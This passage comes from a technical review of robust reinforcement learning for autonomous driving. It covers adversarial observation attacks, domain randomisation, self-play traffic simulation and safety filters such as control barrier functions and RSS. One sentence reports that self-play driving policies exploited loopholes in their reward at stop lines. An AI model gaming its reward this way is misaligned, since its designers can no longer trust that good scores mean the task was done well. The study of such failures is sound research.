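| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

The paper reports that IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9% over earlier methods. This is a relative increase, from 68.2% to 87.2%, or 19 percentage points. IGCARL also cut collisions by 60%, from 31.8% to 12.8% of runs. Without an attack, the car was only slightly slower with IGCARL, averaging 12.6 m/s compared with 13.1 m/s for the ordinary policy.

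But a car that crashes in one left turn out of eight is far from safe, and IGCARL showed no benefit when the errors were small. At ε = 0.01, the ordinary policy's success rate was 3.2 percentage points higher than IGCARL's, though the gap may be due to chance, since IGCARL's results at that limit have a standard deviation of 4 points. Which policy is safer therefore depends on how large the real errors are.

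### Who trained the test adversary?

The attacks in this table come from Fan and colleagues' own adversary, and they don't state whether they trained a new one against each finished policy. The search in step 2 uses the policy under attack, so the altered observations are tailored to each method, but the choice of target acceleration may not be. If the test reused the adversary from IGCARL's training, IGCARL had already been trained against it, and a new adversary might expose weaknesses that the old one didn't. Ma and colleagues trained a new adversary against their finished lane-changing policies for this reason.

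The results suggest that the test adversary was not as strong as it could have been. Both robust methods succeeded more often at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, even though an adversary with the wider limit can do everything that one with the narrower limit can. If the team tested the same policies at both limits, the adversary at 0.05 missed some effective attacks, and IGCARL's true worst-case success rate at that limit is at most 74.5%. If the team trained separate policies for each limit, training with larger errors may instead have made the policies trained for 0.05 more robust.

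The study also supports the idea that steady actions alone are not enough. Fan and colleagues made small changes to five sampled observations and measured how much each policy's action changed. A policy trained with TD3, another standard algorithm, was the most stable of the baselines, but it completed only about 5% of its turns against the adversary at ε = 0.05.

### CARRL: errors at critical moments

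*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARRL, a method that trains a driving policy against an adversary limited to five attacks in a run of up to 30 steps. The attacks are limited because an adversary that interferes at every step leaves the policy with no correct observations to learn from, and because danger in real driving is concentrated in a few moments, such as when a car commits to a turn.

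The adversary must learn when to attack and which acceleration to aim for. Its inputs include the number of attacks it has left and the action the driving policy would take without an attack. Its reward again depends only on collisions. When the adversary doesn't attack, its target acceleration has no effect on the run, so the part that chooses this target is trained only on steps with an attack.

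Rare attacks give the driving policy few examples to learn from. Even if the adversary uses all five attacks in a 30-step run, they make up only 17% of the steps. CARRL therefore stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. A consistency constraint limits how far the action probabilities may move, but only on attacked steps.

In the same type of left turn, the strongest baseline was a version of soft actor-critic with a safety constraint.

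| Limit ε | Collision rate, best baseline | Collision rate, CARRL | Reduction in percentage points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 31.8% | 3.7% | 28.2 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 50.5% | 4.4% | 46.1 | 91% |
| 0.07 | 61.3% | 38.7% | 22.7 | 37% |

The claimed reduction of "at least 22.66%" comes from the last row and is in percentage points, unlike IGCARL's 27.9%. The paper's introduction also pairs the 3.7% collision rate with a 46.1% reduction, but that reduction belongs to the row below.

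Without an attack, CARRL's car averaged 11.0 m/s, 15% less than the fastest baseline. The study didn't include an ordinary policy limited to the same speed, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from slower driving rather than the training method.

Wei and colleagues also removed the limit of five attacks and compared CARRL with a variant trained against continuous attacks. CARRL collided 26.83% less often but succeeded 6.5% less often. If both figures are percentage points, the share of runs that ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn was about 33 points higher for CARRL. In those runs, the car presumably ran out of time while waiting or creeping forward, which could block traffic at a real junction.

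CARRL's 95.6% success rate at ε = 0.05 is higher than IGCARL's 87.2%, but this doesn't show that CARRL is better, because the two methods faced different adversaries. Wei and colleagues did not include IGCARL in their comparison, although the two studies share several authors. Defence-aware training, a baseline in both studies, succeeded in 98.5% of runs without an attack in the IGCARL study but in only 81.7% in the CARRL study, so the details of training and testing evidently matter a lot.

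### From small errors to fog

To compare these limits with real sensing errors, we have to convert ε to metres. The observations are presumably scaled, since an ε of 0.05 would otherwise mean an error of 5 cm, which would hardly cause so many crashes. CARRL's car detects vehicles up to 200 m away. If the software divides each distance by 200 m, an ε of 0.05 allows an error of 10 m. An oncoming car at 15 m/s covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, so the error could easily be the difference between a safe gap and an unsafe one.

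Fog can cause much larger errors. Suppose the perception software misses an oncoming car 40 m away and reports that the road is clear for 200 m. The error is 160 m, or 0.8 on the same scale, which is sixteen times the limit. If ε were raised to 0.8, even a reading of 200 m could mean that a car is 40 m away, so a policy that guards against the worst case would never turn.

Glare that blinds a camera has a similar effect, because it removes information instead of making it slightly wrong. The studies provide no evidence about hidden lane lines, because the policies in IGCARL and CARRL receive a list of vehicles, not a camera image, and they don't steer.

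There is also some evidence that protection against small numerical errors doesn't carry over to changes in the scene. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) studied such changes in a cooking game by placing extra onions and dishes on the kitchen counters before the start. This greatly reduced the rewards of standard policies, and Wang and Liu conclude that existing robust methods may not be suitable for such changes. Their method first teaches the policy to act in the altered kitchen much as it did in the original, then continues reinforcement learning in a mixture of both. A cooking game is very different from driving, but a missing lane marking is also a change in the scene, and training on scenes without markings seems more promising than adding a small error to every observed value.

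The state-adversarial framework could describe fog better than these driving studies do, because its set B(s) can vary by state, whereas IGCARL and CARRL use the same ε in every state. The set could contain only small errors in clear weather, and in fog also include observations that omit every vehicle beyond the visible range. To be safe whether or not such a vehicle exists, the car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, as careful human drivers do. To use a variable set on the road, the car would also have to recognise when visibility is poor.

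### Does weather behave like an opponent?

One objection to all these methods is that they prepare a policy for errors chosen to cause a crash, while the errors caused by fog are not chosen that way. This preparation may make the policy overly cautious, as in other worst-case designs. Defenders can reply that a policy that withstands the most harmful error in a set also withstands every milder one in it.

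The reply is partly correct. If the worst possible adversary causes a collision in 12.8% of runs, natural errors within the same limit can't cause more. But this is only an upper bound, and an unprotected policy may do better when errors are mild, as the ordinary policy did at ε = 0.01. The reply also doesn't hold for errors outside that limit, such as a missing vehicle.

Results under random noise give the objection considerable support. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, random errors lowered the ordinary policies' reward by 8% for the hopper and 3% for the walker, while the humanoid's reward rose. The strongest attacks within the same limits lowered the rewards by 77% to 83%. However, the policies trained with the penalty also earned more than the ordinary ones under random errors, so preparing for an opponent did no harm in milder conditions in these tests.

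Large random errors can be dangerous for a driving policy. In the highway study that added Gaussian noise to the observations, He and colleagues counted collisions per ten drives. In light traffic, noise raised collisions from 0 to 3.0 for one ordinary method, but only from 0 to 0.11 for a second method that limits how much noise changes the policy's actions. In heavy traffic, collisions rose from 0.78 to 2.21 for the ordinary method and from 0.21 to 1.05 for the second. The counts varied widely between tests, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The second method trained on random noise, which suggests that protection against random noise doesn't require an adversary.

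Fan and colleagues also tried random noise, but measured only how much the actions changed. IGCARL's actions changed less than those from defence-aware training. Without collision rates, the results don't show whether the difference would have prevented any crashes.

Neither IGCARL nor CARRL has results in simulated weather. The snow experiment by Jalal Aghdasian and colleagues used an adversary that interfered with the car's actions, not its observations, so it can't show whether a defence against wrong observations helps in snow.

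Random noise is a poor substitute for weather because independent errors mostly cancel out. A dirty lens can distort every measurement in the same direction for minutes, for example by making every gap read 2 m too long. Weather is therefore probably more harmful than independent noise of the same size and less harmful than a learned adversary. Researchers could test this by holding an error constant for several seconds, or by hiding a vehicle until it comes within a set distance, and then counting collisions for policies trained with and without an adversary.

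## Does widely varied simulation protect a car as well as an adversary does?

Designers can prepare a policy for disturbances without training an adversary by varying the simulator's conditions from one drive to the next. One drive might have a steady crosswind, and another a sensor that overestimates every gap by 2 m. This approach, called domain randomisation, is simpler and more stable than adversarial training, and some policies have driven more than a billion simulated kilometres this way. However, the large-scale evidence is about traffic, not weather or grip.

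### Redrawing the simulator for every drive

Domain randomisation works as follows:

1. Choose which parameters to vary, such as friction, mass, brake delay, sensor errors and how aggressively other drivers behave.
2. Choose a range for each one, for example a friction coefficient of 0.1 to 0.8 and a brake delay of 0 to 0.3 seconds.
3. At the start of each rollout, draw a value for every parameter and keep it until the rollout ends.
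4. After a batch of rollouts, adjust the policy to raise their average return. Then go back to step 3.

The policy usually doesn't receive the drawn values, so it has to learn to drive reasonably well under all of them. Training maximises E[R(π, p)], where p stands for the drawn values and R(π, p) is the return of policy π under them. Nothing in the simulator learns to oppose the policy, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning and avoids the instability of alternating training. The rollouts are also independent, so thousands can run in parallel.

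Keeping the values fixed during a rollout makes persistent disturbances common. If the simulator draws a sideways wind acceleration between −0.36 and +0.36 m/s² once per rollout, one rollout in ten has a steady wind above 90% of the limit. Redrawing the wind at every step would almost never produce such a steady wind.

The ranges determine how cautious the policy becomes. On the icy bend, a policy that can't detect ice does best at 19 m/s if 1% of the training drives are icy. If designers make 10% of them icy to give the policy more practice on ice, the best speed drops to 9.5 m/s. If they draw the friction evenly between 0.1 and 0.8, it drops to 7 m/s. That is the highest safe speed on the most slippery road in the range, so training for average performance here makes the policy as cautious as training for the worst case.

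Small details of the sampling matter too. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a flaw in how a standard simulator draws friction. The simulator draws one coefficient for a tyre that grips and another for a tyre that slides, both between 0.5 and 1.2. Sliding friction can't exceed gripping friction, so when the sliding draw is higher, the simulator lowers it to match. With uniform draws, this gives half the simulated surfaces equal gripping and sliding friction. The team instead draws the sliding friction first and then a gripping friction above it. This also makes the ground less slippery, raising the average sliding friction from 0.73 to 0.85.

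Narrow ranges of variation can be enough when the simulator is already accurate. For racing drones, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied mass by 5%, thrust and drag by 10%, and command delay by up to 40 milliseconds. The policies then flew real drones without further training. Wider ranges make learning harder, because the policy faces a different vehicle in every rollout. To address this, *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025), a study of vibrations in a car's powertrain, adds a conventional controller to support the policy while it learns.

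The main weakness of widely varied simulation is that random draws seldom make several conditions extreme at once. Suppose a car crashes only if friction, visibility, brake delay and the behaviour of the driver behind are all in the worst 5% of their ranges. With independent draws, this happens in one rollout out of 160,000, and that rollout has little effect on an average over all rollouts.

### Training on the lowest-scoring drives

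*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) gives the bad draws more weight. It simulates 240 rollouts, each with newly drawn parameters, ranks them by return, and updates the policy using only the lowest-scoring share, ε (unrelated to the limit on observation errors). With ε = 0.1, it uses only 24 rollouts, which approximately maximises the CVaR over the worst 10% of conditions. With ε = 1, the method is plain domain randomisation.

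The team tested it on a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward, varying the robot's mass, the ground friction and two properties of the joints. A return of about 2,500 means the robot finished the run without falling. The last column below is an estimate of how often the robot failed, based on that threshold and the percentiles in the paper.

| Training | Average return | 10th percentile | Test conditions with a return below 2,500 |
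|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 50–75% |
| All draws (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 25–50% |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 25–50% |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 10–25% |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 5–10% |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 5–10% |

Plain randomisation nearly doubled the average return, but the robot still fell in more than a quarter of the test conditions. Training on the worst 10% reduced that share to less than a tenth and lowered the average return by only 5%. Training on the worst 5% lowered the average return by another 6% without a clear benefit.

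Starting with a small ε made training unstable. A policy that learns only from its worst rollouts gets little information about what works, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used all the rollouts for the first 100 updates and only the worst fraction ε after that. Adversarial training has a similar problem when the adversary is too strong at the start.

When the team fixed the robot's mass during training and varied only the other parameters, the policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when they varied the mass too. This is encouraging for cars, because no simulator can include every property of a real vehicle.

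Designers can also correct the ranges with real data. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this with a simulated target robot whose mass and friction were far from the values they had assumed. After each run on the target, their method raised the probability of drawing the parameter values that best explained the robot's motion. It found a good policy after 11 runs, while learning from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000. For a car, however, data from a dry summer would concentrate the draws on dry roads, so designers would have to keep ice in the range even if the test car had never driven on it.

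### Policies that recognise the conditions

A policy that drives the same way in all conditions has to compromise between them. An adaptive policy infers the current conditions from its recent commands and the car's response. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes how training can use hidden values, such as friction, that are available in the simulator. For example, designers can train an estimator to predict friction from the last few seconds of motion, and train the policy to use that estimate. On a real road, the car has only the estimate. Designers can also give the policy a memory and let it learn what to remember. Memory helped in the snow experiment by Jalal Aghdasian and colleagues, although friction changed only between training and testing.

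On the icy bend, a car that always recognises ice in time averages 18.9 m/s without crashing, which is better than either fixed speed. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car needs 69 m to slow from 19 to 9.5 m/s, so it has to recognise the ice at least that far before the bend. If it recognises the ice only 30 m before, it enters the bend at 15.6 m/s, above the limit of 9.9 m/s, and leaves the road. If it notices only when it starts to slide in the bend, it cannot recover.

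Gentle driving also provides little information about grip. A car that brakes at 1 m/s² slows almost equally on ice and on a dry road, so it learns only that the friction coefficient is at least about 0.1. If it tries to brake at 3 m/s² for half a second, it loses 1.5 m/s on a dry road but only about 1 m/s on the ice. An adaptive policy may therefore need to learn to test the brakes before a bend. This test fails if only the bend is icy, for instance because it lies in the shade. The car's recent motion reflects only the road it has already covered, so it would need a camera, a temperature reading or a warning from another car to detect such a patch.

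Training on the average score barely rewards a policy for recognising ice every time. Suppose it recognises nine out of ten icy bends in time and takes the tenth at 19 m/s. Its average score is 18.8, almost the same as with perfect recognition, but it has a 9.5% chance of leaving the road over a hundred bends. The chance is 63% for a car that never recognises ice and zero for one that always drives slowly. Adaptive policies therefore benefit from training on the worst cases too.

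### Learning to drive among copies of itself

Designers can vary other road users in many more ways than a list of physical parameters allows. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained one policy to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulator ran 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimated the cost at under $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the run.

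The road users behave differently because the simulator gives each one its own randomly drawn reward weights. Some are cautious, others care little about red lights, and a few are willing to drive against traffic. Each receives only its own weights, so it can't predict how the others will behave. The team also made as many as 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and had as many as 10% brake sharply for no reason. It varied vehicle sizes and the timing of traffic lights, and switched the lights off entirely in a fifth of the rollouts.

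Most of this driving is uneventful, so the method discards about 80% of the decisions before each update. It keeps those whose outcome was clearly better or worse than expected, whereas EPOpt keeps the runs with the lowest total return. Discarding the uneventful decisions more than doubled the speed of training and seemed to make the policy more robust.

The finished policy achieved the best scores at the time on three driving benchmarks without training on data from any of them. In nuPlan, which is based on recorded traffic from several cities, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the team judged none of them to be the policy's fault. In Waymax, Waymo's simulator, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios (0.4%), and the team considered five of them avoidable. In many of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scenario started with a collision. The team made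 these judgements itself, but it published videos of all the incidents.

The best-known result is that the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team measured it in its own simulator after reducing the random noise and setting every road user to prioritise safety. The policy therefore drove among careful copies of itself, at an average speed of about 20 km/h. For reference, the paper cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, but they share the road with strangers and drive in all weathers.

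Later studies suggest that the quality of the simulated traffic matters a lot. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a team preparing a car for Tartu, Estonia, used similar methods but trained only on a map of that city. Its policies scored lower than Gigaflow's on two benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, exploited loopholes in the reward at stop lines, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. A car that trains among copies of itself can learn to rely on others giving way as it would. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this kind of difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads.

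More varied maps clearly help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often policies collided when they trained on different numbers of maps and then drove among rule-following cars:

| Training maps | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| 100 | 34.6% | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 3.2% |
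| 50,000 | 7.6% | 3.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the first thousand maps. Examples of human driving can replace some of this variety. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the collision rate from 34.6% to 22.4%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 25.5%.

### Practising on difficult recordings

Designers can also take difficult situations from real driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) split more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second scenes. A separate model estimated how likely each scene was to end in a collision or near miss, and the team trained policies on the most difficult 10%.

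Their method combines reinforcement learning with imitation. It maximises

expected return + λ × how likely the policy is to choose the recorded driver's actions

where the weight λ sets the balance between the two. The reward covers only safety. It falls when the car comes within 1 m of another road user or of the road's edge. Imitation teaches the policy everything else, such as how fast people normally drive. A failure in the table below is a collision or leaving the road, and "progress" is the distance driven compared with the recorded car.

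| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across all scenes it had no such advantage, and its car travelled a shorter distance. The method therefore traded some speed for the extra safety, though Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without many more failures.

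The other road users in this simulator replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. If the car slowed down more than the recorded one had, a vehicle that would have braked in reality might hit it from behind. The team classified 40 of the combined method's failures, and 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the car, compared with 6 out of 40 for the better imitation method. The combined method's true benefit may therefore be larger than the table shows.

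The combined method failed in 3.6% of the hardest scenes when trained on only the hardest 1% of scenes, compared with 2.6% when trained on the hardest 10%. Similarly, EPOpt showed no clear benefit from going from the worst 10% to the worst 5%. But the hardest 1% contained only a tenth as many scenes as the hardest 10%, so a lack of data may explain the higher failure rate.

### Learning from disengagements

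Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, start from moments when a safety driver took over. They analysed 2,843 disengagements of driverless taxis under test in Beijing and Guangzhou. A recording of one disengagement is too little to train on directly, and some drivers take over for reasons unrelated to the policy. The method therefore looks for a cause first:

1. A prediction model learns from the policy's earlier training how other road users normally move.
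2. For each road user in the recording, the model generates 1,000 possible positions a short time ahead. If the real position has a probability below 0.01%, the behaviour counts as unfamiliar.
3. The first unfamiliar moment marks the start of the cause, for example when a pedestrian who seemed about to wait speeds up instead. If no such moment exists, the method discards the case.
4. The simulator rebuilds the scene and trains the policy on many variations of it. Some repeat the unfamiliar behaviour, and in others the road user behaves normally, so that the policy doesn't learn to brake for everyone.

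The method correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 frames of normal driving, which stood in for takeovers without a cause. Limiting it to road users within 20 m raised this to 99.7%.

The team then rebuilt 200 disengagements in the CARLA simulator: 100 in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road, and 100 in which an overtaking car suddenly cuts in. They trained on at most five of each type. In runs that ended in neither a collision nor a pass, the car got stuck.

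| Training | Crossing: collided | Crossing: passed | Cutting in: collided | Cutting in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Variations from a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

DRARL did better than variations started from a random moment, which suggests that finding the right starting point matters. Starting from the moment when the driver took over brought almost no improvement, presumably because the policy had already made its mistake. DRARL's car got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases and 13% of the others, although Zhou and colleagues claim that the method avoids excessive caution. The policy trained on replays never got stuck. The two types of case were also quite uniform, so it's uncertain how well DRARL would work on the full variety of disengagements.

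### Traffic is not weather

A policy that copes well with other drivers may still fail on ice. Gigaflow varies how strongly a car responds to the pedals and steering by about a quarter, but it has no parameter for friction or weather. Every car can brake at up to 5 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.51. At that rate, a car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 40 m. On snow with a coefficient of 0.3, a real car would need 68 m, so a following distance that is safe in Gigaflow could cause a crash. The policy also receives exact values for how its car responds to the controls, which a real car would have to estimate.

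Lu and colleagues likewise model the car with a simple bicycle model in which the tyres don't slide. DRARL is more fundamentally limited because it looks for the causes of a driver takeover only in the behaviour of other road users. If a driver took over because the car slid on ice, the method would probably find nothing unusual and discard the case.

The evidence on grip comes from much smaller experiments. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) varied either the friction alone or all the properties of a simulated racing car. The changes in friction represented dust and temperature on a racetrack, not ice. As the variation in friction increased, lap times tended to get longer and the car strayed less from the track. Too much variation in all the properties at once made performance worse. The paper also found that randomisation can't fully make up for an inaccurate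 model of the car.

*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) comes closer to winter driving. It tested policies that slide a vehicle through figures of eight, with tyre settings that seem to correspond to friction coefficients of 0.2 to 0.5. Each policy was trained without one kind of randomisation and then tested in 100 simulated trials.

| Randomisation in training | Successful trials |
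|---|---|
| Everything varied | 75% |
| Without varied tyres | 73% |
| Without varied routes | 73% |
| Without varied starting positions and speeds | 46% |
| Without random disturbances to the motion | 80% |

Varying the tyres made almost no difference, while varying the starting state made a large one. A likely explanation is that a policy that often starts in awkward positions learns to recover from them, whatever caused them. The other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

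Only the policy trained with everything varied worked on the real vehicle, although the one trained without random disturbances had scored slightly higher in simulation. The bicycle robot in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* performed about equally well in simulation with and without randomisation. A simulated test can therefore miss the benefit randomisation is meant to provide, which is to help the policy cope with what the simulator leaves out.

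### Choosing between variety and an adversary

None of these driving studies compares domain randomisation directly with a learned adversary, so the choice between them depends on indirect evidence. Ma et al. didn't train a policy on random disturbances, and neither Cusumano-Towner et al. nor Lu et al. trained an adversary to oppose the policy. Rajeswaran et al. compare different ways of using random draws, but on legged robots.

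The best argument for an adversary is that it searches for failures. An adversary rewarded for every crash may easily find a combination that random draws produce once in 160,000 rollouts. It can also time a disturbance within a drive, much as Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushed the cart in the direction it was already moving. A friction value drawn once per rollout can't be timed this way, and EPOpt can only select from the conditions that the simulator draws.

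But the adversary's search often ends in unhelpful conditions, such as the completely blocked lane in Huang and colleagues' merging task, or unrealistic changes in friction. Designers then have to adjust the adversary's strength and reward until the training works.

The best argument for randomisation is that it keeps working as the amount of simulation grows. In a training run with a trillion decisions, as in Gigaflow, a situation that occurs once in 160,000 decisions comes up about six million times. Discarding uneventful decisions makes these situations a larger share of the training data. But scale doesn't help with conditions that the simulator can't produce, such as ice if it only models dry roads.

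For traffic, the evidence for varied simulation is much stronger than for adversarial training, particularly when designers concentrate on the harder cases. For ice, wind and fog, neither method has been shown to work at scale, but the hazards are well known and designers can simulate them directly. Varied simulation seems the better starting point here too, provided the ranges include real ice and the disturbances last as long as real ones. An adversary could then look for failures that the ranges missed.

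## Can collisions be ruled out instead of only made rarer?

Training on varied simulation or against an adversary can make crashes rarer, but it can't guarantee that a policy will never choose a dangerous action. A safety filter is meant to provide that guarantee. It checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces the action if some disturbance in the disturbance set could then force a collision. If the filter works perfectly and all disturbances stay inside the set, the car can't crash, however bad its policy is. Both conditions are hard to meet on a real road.

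### States from which the car can stay safe

The filter has to keep the car inside the robust invariant set. From any state in this set, the car can stay safe forever under any permitted disturbance. If the filter blocked only actions that cause a collision in the next step, it would often act too late for the car to stop.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, define this set with a safety value. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who surveyed motion planning.) Let h(x) be the margin to danger in state x, which is negative once the car is in danger. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it drives as safely as possible against the worst disturbances. It satisfies

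V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }

where u is the car's action and d is the disturbance. The robust invariant set contains all states with V(x) ≥ 0. Unlike the recursion for a robust Markov decision process, this one doesn't add up rewards, so hours of good driving can't make up for one crash.

For example, suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle on a road whose friction coefficient could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The margin h is the gap in metres. At a coefficient of 0.3, the car can brake at about 3 m/s². With steps of one second, the calculation starts with a stopped car and works up:

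- at 0 m/s, the gap no longer changes, so V = gap;
- at 3 m/s, full braking stops the car after 1.5 m, so V = gap − 1.5;
- at 6 m/s, full braking takes the car 4.5 m further and slows it to 3 m/s, from where it needs another 1.5 m, so V = gap − 6;
- at 9 m/s, the first second of braking takes 7.5 m, so V = gap − 13.5.

The maximum over u selects full braking, because coasting for a second at 6 m/s would reduce V to gap − 12. The minimum over d selects a friction of 0.3, although at 0.8 the car would need only 2.3 m to stop from 6 m/s. At 20 m/s and a friction of 0.3, the car needs about 67 m to stop, or 68 m without rounding the deceleration. If the gap is 50 m, h is 50 but V is about −18, so the car hasn't hit anything yet but may no longer be able to avoid a collision.

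### How strongly to intervene

Suppose the car is travelling at 6 m/s with a gap of 10 m, so V is 4. The policy wants to coast for another second, which would reduce V to −2. The filter has to prevent this, but it can do so in several ways:

| Rule | Braking | V one second later |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the safest action | 3.0 m/s² | 4 m |
| Make the smallest change that keeps V at zero or above | 0.85 m/s² | 0 m |
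| Make the smallest change that lets V fall by at most half | 1.8 m/s² | 2 m |

Switching to the safest action makes the car brake hard at every intervention. Keeping V just above zero allows gentler braking at first, but the car then has to brake fully for the rest of the way. Limiting how fast V can fall spreads the braking more evenly.

### Three ways to build a filter

Reachability analysis calculates V for every state, usually on a grid. This gives the largest possible safe set, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid for gap and speed has 10,000 points, while one for a vehicle model with eight variables has 10¹⁶. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V for larger problems.

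Control barrier functions avoid calculating V exactly. The designer chooses a function B that is negative in every dangerous state and shows that some action always keeps B from falling too fast, whatever the disturbance. The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the policy's choice, as in the last row of the table.

It is easy to find a barrier function that works but is overly cautious. For the car above, B = gap − 7 × speed works at any speed up to 21 m/s, because braking at 3 m/s² then reduces 7 × speed at least as fast as the gap shrinks. But it requires a gap of 140 m at 20 m/s, about twice what the car needs, and 42 m at 6 m/s, seven times what it needs.

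Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* that V is itself a valid barrier function. A filter can therefore combine the large safe set from reachability analysis with the smoother interventions of a barrier function.

Rule-based filters use a formula for the safe distance. The best-known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology company. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains, a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake as it likes within its physical limits. If it gets too close, it must make a prescribed response, such as braking. The safe distance behind another car is

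v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes, the rear car accelerates during this time at its maximum rate, a. It then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at b_f at most.

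For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40 m.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can fail if the rear car brakes better than the front one. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) gives a separate calculation for this case. Suppose the rear car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 15 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². If the rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and doesn't accelerate during that time, the formula gives a gap of 6.9 m. But the rear car is still faster when it starts braking, so it needs a gap of 9.1 m to avoid touching the front car while both are moving.

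RSS also offers a weaker guarantee than a robust invariant set does. According to *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), RSS aims to guarantee that a car won't cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. For example, a self-driving car with winter tyres can obey RSS on ice and still be hit from behind by a car with summer tyres.

### Learning the safe set

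Li and colleagues train three neural networks together to find the robust invariant set. One estimates V, one chooses actions to raise it, and the third, an adversary, chooses disturbances to lower it. The recursion includes a small share of the current margin, h(x), to make training converge. This slightly overestimates V, because the current margin is never smaller than the worst future one, so the resulting set could include a few unsafe states.

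They first tested the method on an object moving along a line, for which the correct set is known. The disturbance could cancel up to half of the object's braking force, which can double its stopping distance. The learned boundary closely matched the correct one.

The main algorithm trains another policy to earn reward while staying inside the learned set. In one task, a cart had to move to a target while keeping a pole within 0.2 radians (11°) of upright. In the other, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while staying between two heights. Disturbances could reach half the maximum control input. The finished policies from five training runs did not violate the limits, with or without disturbances. Two existing safe-learning methods violated them substantially under the adversary's disturbances.

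However, the test reused the adversary from training, and a new adversary might have found violations. The training objective also constrains the average safety value over many states, so a large margin in one state can offset a negative value in another. The finished policy has no filter to override it. The results are therefore evidence that the policies were safe in these tasks, but they don't prove that the policies always will be. Violations were also considerable during training, so Li and colleagues say that training must take place in a simulator.

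*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) describes a closely related method from about the same time. Later work has moved towards larger systems and real machines. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reports that adversarially learned filters kept a four-legged robot upright while people pulled hard on it.

In simulation, Oh and colleagues tested a four-legged robot against a learned adversary in 50 trials. The robot stayed safe in 16% of trials without a filter, 38% with a filter that switched to the safest action, and 100% with a filter based on a barrier function. A switching filter would be perfectly safe if V were exact, so the 38% result shows how much safety can be lost when V is a learned approximation.

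### A policy with a safe-distance mask

He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine adversarial training with RSS. Their policy can accelerate, brake, keep its current speed, or change lane to the left or right. A mask compares the gaps around the car with a version of the RSS distance in which braking builds up gradually. It then sets the probability of some actions to zero:

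- accelerating, if the gap ahead is too short;
- braking, if the gap behind is too short;
- changing lane, if a gap in the new lane is too short, using a larger safe distance.

The mask operates during training and testing. In simulated highway traffic, the masked policy had no collisions at any of three traffic densities. The table shows the results in the densest traffic, where the adversary altered the policy's observations. "Observation-robust training" is the group's lane-change method from 2022.

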